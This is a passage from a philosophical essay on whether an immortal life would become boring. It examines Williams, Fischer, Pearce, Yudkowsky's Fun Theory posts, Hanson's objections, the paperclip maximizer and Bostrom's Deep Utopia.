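Others think ordinary human desires would last well enough without redesign. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, suspect that Williams imagines projects as books in a large but finite library. They reply that people keep writing new books, and that an old one can mean something different after another few centuries of experience. They also rely on Fischer's 1994 distinction between "self-exhausting" pleasures, which you may not want again, and "repeatable" ones such as good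 food, music and sex. They quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years.

Water is a poor example because thirst is what Williams calls a conditional desire. Someone can enjoy every glass and still have no reason to want another century of getting thirsty and drinking. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give a better example, an endless life with some good meals and music every week and great sex once a month. They admit that this life lacks much of what people value most, such as love and achievement, but find it implausible that the person living it would have no reason to prefer it to death.

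Gorman objects that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure, so a pleasure prevents boredom only if it stays interesting. Gorman seems right about boredom, but Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin need only show that the person has some reason to live. If they are right, a life can be worth continuing without novel problems, and Yudkowsky's stronger claim is false.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also point to projects that benefit other people, such as curing diseases, and argue that new diseases will keep appearing. Gorman thinks Williams goes too far in saying that all categorical desires run out, and suggests that wanting to do one good deed a day could give someone a reason to live forever. These answers work better in our world than in the essay's, where people would have few needs they couldn't meet themselves. Gorman's other example, always wanting to paint your best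 picture yet, fits the essay better because it depends on improving at something rather than on anyone's misfortune.

A related worry is that immortals would put everything off because they would always have time later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people immune to ageing and disease could still die in accidents, and cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that they would live 5,775 years on average. At a constant risk, fewer than one in five would reach ten thousand years and almost nobody would reach a million. But Yudkowsky promises safety from accidents too, so he can't use this answer. The tension he wants to build into each subgoal might create some urgency, although people would be setting their own deadlines.

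Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, question the psychology behind Williams's argument. They distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting condition of the person. Williams's argument depends on habitual boredom, but tiring of a particular task is situational and doesn't show that enough repetition would make anyone tire of everything. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams gives no persuasive argument that an immortal must become bored, even one whose categorical desires never change.

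Gorman agrees that boredom isn't inevitable for everyone, but thinks optimists are too confident that they would escape it. Nobody has lived long enough to find out whether their interests will last, so Gorman argues that taking an elixir of immortality means risking an infinite loss for an infinite gain. This is probably the best recent argument on Williams's side, but it is much weaker if people can stop taking the elixir. Elina's elixir lasted three hundred years and she could refuse the next dose, so someone in her position who guessed wrong would lose only a finite amount.

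### Pearce's alternative

Pearce thinks that looking for more things to do is a mistake, because the brain limits how happy anything can make us. Its feedback mechanisms lower our mood again after every success, and would leave most people "periodically bored, depressed or angst-ridden in a recreated Garden of Eden". He predicts that virtual worlds that satisfied every wish would disappoint people for the same reason, unless someone also repaired the brain's reward system. If he's right, an infinite Fun Space wouldn't be enough, because minds with human reward systems would get used to it.

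Pearce proposes redesigning the brain through genetic engineering so that life is always somewhere between good and wonderful. Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat this as wireheading, and say that even uninterrupted dishwashing would be continuous fun for such a mind. That describes uniform bliss, which Pearce allows as a personal choice but doesn't advocate. In the future he prefers, washing dishes all day would feel wonderful, but better activities would feel even more wonderful, and such differences would guide behaviour as pain and boredom do now.

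Pearce also denies that happy people would do nothing. Increased dopamine function strengthens motivation, and according to HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of his replies to critics, it widens the range of activities people find rewarding. The same page notes that dopamine-blocking drugs tend to reduce novelty-seeking. This matters for Williams's objection because Pearce offers more desires as well as better moods. Removing boredom alone would not prevent the end state Williams feared, which Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, describes as indifference to the world and to ourselves. A cheerful person could be just as indifferent. Sandberg (2006), in *Draft Paper on Boredom and Superlongevity*, similarly takes boredom as a sign that an activity lacks meaning for us, which can steer us away from fruitless tasks.

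Pearce and Yudkowsky would both keep some signal that it's time to do something else. Their main difference is over what happens if new things run out. For Yudkowsky the fun would end, whereas for Pearce life would fall to its least pleasant level, which would still be very pleasant. They also disagree about whether the activities themselves matter. Pearce says that the things people chase in the hope of happiness have "no inherent value whatsoever". In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky asks whether we should care about the things that make us happy apart from the happiness they bring, and his contempt for blissing out depends on answering yes.

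Pearce faces Williams's dilemma too. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, a 2025 interview with William Joy, he says that a higher baseline of happiness "doesn't oblige you to change your values", your relationships or your preferences. That would be a good answer to the dilemma, because you could still want the future for the reasons you already have. But he immediately adds that this is what he tells a conservative audience, and later says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". Some evidence for the modest version comes from rare people such as Jo Cameron, who are naturally extremely happy, though their happiness still varies. They show that a high baseline is compatible with a human life of ordinary length, but not that it would keep life worth living for ten thousand years.

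### What each side has to show

Williams's defenders need to show that every human character would eventually run out of interests, including interests it could acquire through many small changes. Gorman doesn't think they can. The weaker claim that boredom is a serious risk only counts against immortality if you can't choose to end it. Fischer needs to show only that ordinary pleasures and projects would remain a reason to live for one kind of person, but he has to find projects that don't depend on other people being ill or in trouble.

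Pearce has to show that people with his redesigned brains would still care about particular things, and that people today have reason to want the changes that would produce such brains. Yudkowsky also needs a series of changes that would turn an ordinary human into a transhuman who loves ever-harder problems. Each change has to appeal to the person making it for some reason besides avoiding an eternity of boredom. Curiosity looks like a better starting point than hunger, because many people already value understanding for its own sake.

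## What the 2009 sequence added, and what a good future must contain

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of blog posts that began with *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* on 17 December 2008 and ended with *31 Laws of Fun* on 26 January 2009. In 2002 he had wanted to show that an endless life could escape boredom, but now he asked what a future must contain for anyone to want to live in it. The *Fun Theory* page on LessWrong, the community site that hosts the posts, gives the short answer that a good life has many ingredients, such as love, learning and challenge, and that maximizing any one of them would sacrifice the rest.

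Several posts return to topics from the 2002 essay, some of which Yudkowsky had changed his mind about. *Complex Novelty* covers Fun Space, *Emotional Involvement* covers the drives, *Changing Emotions* covers the redesign of minds, and *Higher Purpose* covers altruism in a safe world.

| Subject | In 2002 | In 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | Smarter minds have a larger Fun Space | People should get smarter only as fast as they can absorb the change |
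| Emotional involvement | Drives should reward progress on subtasks as well as the final goal | Life also needs long-term consequences, which a string of great video games doesn't provide |
| Redesigned emotions | Acceptable, even desirable | Change the environment first, and prefer small changes to minds over big ones |
| Altruism | Help a loved one to conquer a kingdom in a game | Care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects |
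| Fiction | Present-day readers won't enjoy stories of daily life after the Singularity | Authors can try, within strict limits |

Yudkowsky's view of emotions changed the most. In 2002 he saw "no point in being too faithful to the human mode of existence", but by 2009 he thought tampering with minds was far more fraught than tampering with bodies or surroundings. Smaller changes to the mind make it easier to see why someone today would want the resulting life, which was the weak point of the earlier proposal. But they also make it harder to attach hunger to mathematics.

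### Challenge and superior minds

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from the forecast that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Games take effort, so players will want software that gets them past the hard parts. One programmer would then make the game harder while another makes it easier, and the efficient solution would be for players to stare forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

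He concludes that a lasting purpose must be good to pursue as well as good to achieve. Many important goals fail this test. If you had spent twenty enjoyable years working on a cure for cancer and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should take it, even though you would then need something else to do, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs your fun.

Yudkowsky describes this as valuing "4D states" over 3D ones. A 3D valuation scores the world at one moment, and a 4D valuation scores a stretch of history. A reader objected that the distinction makes no difference because people store memories physically, so the 3D state already includes a record of the past. But records can be false, and if two people have the same memory of winning a race that one ran and the other only had implanted, a valuation based on their present brains must score them equally. Yudkowsky wants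 the runner to score higher, and asks for real opponents, a real chance of losing, and a win that depends on your own skill and willpower.

A reader commented in 2025 that none of this feels new anymore, because self-help books discuss challenge and valuing the journey over the destination. That's fair, but self-help books don't usually have to explain why you should take on a challenge when a machine could do it for you.

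Yudkowsky also wants people to grow stronger over time. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas imagined utopias tend to give people more and more buttons whose effects are increasingly hard to understand. He advises asking what the inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they understand.

The 2002 essay barely discussed minds more powerful than one's own. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky takes up the subject using the example of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are healthy, beautiful and rich, and usually choose to die after about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything and don't need the humans, who still need to be needed. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats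 the White Witch while the human children are "just along for the ride".

This is a different problem from running out of things to do. The Culture could have an infinite Fun Space, and its people would still know that a Mind could do any of it better and almost instantly. Yudkowsky sees two solutions. One is to keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field, and the other is to give human-level minds emotions that keep the comparison from hurting them. For people already alive, he prefers the first. He would start with a superintelligence that has no experiences and isn't a person, and let humans grow into Minds at a rate that suits them.

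One commenter pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and thought it "an odd moral stance" to hold that person back because the neighbours aren't ready. Yudkowsky's plan does seem to need such a limit on how fast people can enhance themselves, and he doesn't say who would set it or what would justify it.

His advice to authors follows from the same concerns. In 2002 he thought present-day readers would find stories about our own world more moving, because our emotions suit a hostile universe. In 2009 he still held that fiction can't change its readers' emotions, so a story has to leave out some things that a real future might include, such as a life entirely without pain. He thought a story was still possible within that limit, and that it should describe a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, because the first moment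 of good news is misleading. A heaven with gold streets and no work might not be so much fun for a peasant two months after arriving. The characters' lives won't become boringly easy "so long as they can make things difficult for each other".

### Why boredom became a value

In 2002 Yudkowsky allowed that there might be an objective morality, in which case fun would probably have nothing to do with the real problem and his essay would be "totally irrelevant". By December 2008 he had given up that possibility. In *Amputation of Destiny* he writes that there is "nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future". If so, what people find worthwhile can't be irrelevant, and someone has to work out what it is.

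*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) is Yudkowsky's argument for novelty. He lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. Boredom is usually seen instead as a threat to an immortal life.

Boredom deserves this praise only if it is selective. You wouldn't want to get bored with breathing, and an uploaded mind wouldn't want to get bored with switching transistors. Yudkowsky exempts such low-level repetition, as he did in 2002, and now exempts the highest-level activities too. A scientist would be making a mistake if she got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board. Activities in between, such as playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* repeatedly, should get boring, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time, because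 the player learns nothing from the change.

Some commenters preferred a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with whatever serves another goal. For example, nobody tires of making Mario jump, because jumping moves him through the level. But assembly-line work is a standard example of boredom, even though it serves the goal of getting paid. The rule works better for things we do without attention, like breathing or driving a familiar road.

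Yudkowsky's central claim is that humans want a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake, as a terminal value. Evolution gave our ancestors boredom because exploring helped them survive and reproduce. We now explore whether or not it helps, just as people enjoy sex while using contraception.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that this might be Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not the human one. Many people, he said, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they do want novelty, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two, Hanson thinks they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

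Other readers asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema. Few people like exact repetition, but Hanson's point still holds. Yudkowsky defines novelty by what there is to learn, and much ordinary variety, such as a varied menu, would not meet that definition because it teaches little.

Yudkowsky has a better defence in the post itself, where he says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, not how our emotions work now. But then he is recommending novelty, and people who like bowling can decline it. One commenter suggested that the bowlers split the universe's resources equally with the people who need ever more complex games. The bowlers would use less, so their half would last longer. This seems reasonable, and the weaker claim of the 2002 essay allows for it.

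### The machine that never gets bored

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not value novelty for its own sake, even though an agent that never explores will miss better ways to get what it wants. His example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would research better methods for as long as doing so helped it make more paperclips, and then repeat the best method it had found forever.

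As a rough calculation, suppose the machine has a billion years and spends each one either on research or on production. A year of research means giving up a year's output, so it is worthwhile only if it raises output by a fraction larger than about one divided by the number of years remaining. If the first year of research raises output by 100%, the second by a quarter, the third by a ninth and so on, the machine should stop after about 32,000 years and repeat itself for the other 99.997% of the time. If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half in the second year, a third in the third and so on, it should do research for half a billion years and repeat itself for the other half billion.

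Tim Tyler, a regular critic in the comments, argued that Yudkowsky had picked a case in which the search was already over. While there is still much to explore, an efficient agent avoids repeating itself, which Tyler calls boredom. A gold-mining machine would keep digging holes but would tire of unprofitable research. On this view, any competent agent gets bored without being designed to. Another critic made a similar point about search patterns that mix many short moves with occasional long ones, which fruit flies and the coast guard both use because they are mathematically optimal.

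Tyler is right about the first phase, which lasts longer than mammals have existed in the second version of the calculation. It might even produce remarkable science. But boredom that exists only as a means goes away once exploring is no longer useful. The 2002 essay was about that situation, in which people have everything they need and as much time as they want. The machine would also ignore most of Fun Space from the start, because it has no reason to explore anything unrelated to paperclips.

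Yudkowsky allowed that evolved aliens might acquire roughly the same boredom as humans. One commenter rated the chance of this as medium, because brains commonly get used to whatever stays the same. The commenter rated the chance for a paperclip maximizer as low. These ratings came without numbers, and another reader complained that there were hardly any arguments.

### Writing down what matters

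On 29 January 2009, three days after the last of the Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated. If you specify all but one part of it, you may lose nearly everything. His first example is a mind with every human value except boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another mind has all our favourite feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything, so it feels that it has made a great discovery without making one.

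The conclusion depends on the mind having no rivals. Some readers thought the danger came from a single optimizer with an overwhelming advantage, and that a world of competing minds would stay complex because each would have to keep adapting. Competition might well keep minds exploring, but it favors exploration only as a means, so it doesn't ensure that anyone would enjoy exploring, or that the winning minds could enjoy anything.

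If value is fragile in this way, giving a powerful AI a list of good things to pursue would be dangerous, because the list could leave something out. At the end of the long list in *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky remarks that he "didn't happen to write about humor". That omission is harmless in advice to novelists, but in the goals of a machine that was going to rearrange the galaxy, it could lead to a future without humor.

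Lists also go out of date. Yudkowsky thinks that Benjamin Franklin, brought into our time, would be delighted by some things and horrified by others, and that some of the things that horrified him would be real improvements. In *Eutopia is Scary* he expects a good future to discomfort us for the same reason. If Franklin had set the values of the twenty-first century in advance, he would have ruled out some of those improvements.

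Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative to following a list in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. *Amputation of Destiny* describes this method as carefully leaving open any moral question that people haven't yet settled. The programmers wouldn't have to remember to include humour, as long as the method found it in the people it studied.

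One difficulty with the method is telling growth from mere change. A commenter asked how we know that Franklin's horror would be mistaken, since his moral thinking might have been better than ours. Another feared that a future built from everyone's extrapolated values could still horrify him. Someone replied that the horror probably wouldn't last long, but that isn't much comfort, because Peer isn't horrified by carving table legs either. The extrapolation has to distinguish people who stop objecting because they have understood something from people who stop because something has changed them.

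Extrapolation also can't guarantee novelty. If Hanson's contented winners would still be content after learning everything relevant, extrapolation would give no reason to change their lives. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom is therefore a prediction about what people would want on reflection, and it could be wrong.

### Readers who would choose bliss

Some of his readers already disagreed. One saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere. A reader of *Complex Novelty* said orgasmium didn't horrify him. He thought it would be worse to spend eternity like Sisyphus, proving theorems that made his life no easier.

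In the comments on *High Challenge*, one reader argued that anyone who tried orgasmium, even briefly, would never want it to stop. Another answered that people whose brains had turned to jelly wouldn't object either. The reply was that a blissful brain still has experiences and separate software could keep it safe. The lack of complaints afterwards doesn't prove either side right, but the comparison with jelly is unfair because jelly doesn't feel anything.

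Yudkowsky answers, "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." He no longer believes in a morality beyond human preferences, so he can't appeal to one against a reader who does want that. He can only say that the reader is unusual or would change their mind after thinking about it properly.

*Against Against Boredom*, a later LessWrong post, offers a more general reason to keep boredom. It argues that editing boredom out would serve our feelings at the expense of our well-being. The post sketches a toy moral theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. Death scores worst, since a dead agent can't affect anything, and a mind locked into one perfect moment presumably does little better. But simply counting states would make every change in the colour of Mario's pixels a new one. To exclude these, the theory would need an account of which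 differences matter, which is what Yudkowsky was trying to supply.

### When the machine can play for you

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up a harder version of the problem. *David Udell's Shortform* summarizes the premise as a successful Singularity after which machines would be better than us at our leisure as well as our work. You would never need to study for fun, and working through a textbook to learn would be "just masochism", because a benevolent AI could put the knowledge straight into your head.

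The 2002 essay doesn't address this, because it assumes that people have to solve problems to get the solutions. In Bostrom's world, people could have an endless supply of new problems and still no longer have a reason to solve any of them.

*High Challenge* contains part of an answer. A machine can tell you a theorem, but it can't satisfy your desire to have worked it out yourself. It could give you a false memory of doing so, but that isn't what you wanted. So some goals would remain even if machines were perfect, provided that people value the process itself.

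It may be hard to go on valuing solving a problem yourself when the answer is always available. In 2002 Yudkowsky was willing to remove the feeling that a difficulty is real only when it can't be avoided. In *31 Laws of Fun* he observes that a way around a challenge makes it feel less real even to people who refuse to take it, and he warns against assuming that more options are always better. This suggests leaving the feeling alone and changing the world instead, by having an AI sometimes decline to help and tell people to work out the answer themselves. The AI should still provide a cure for cancer, so someone has to decide which problems are worth leaving unsolved.
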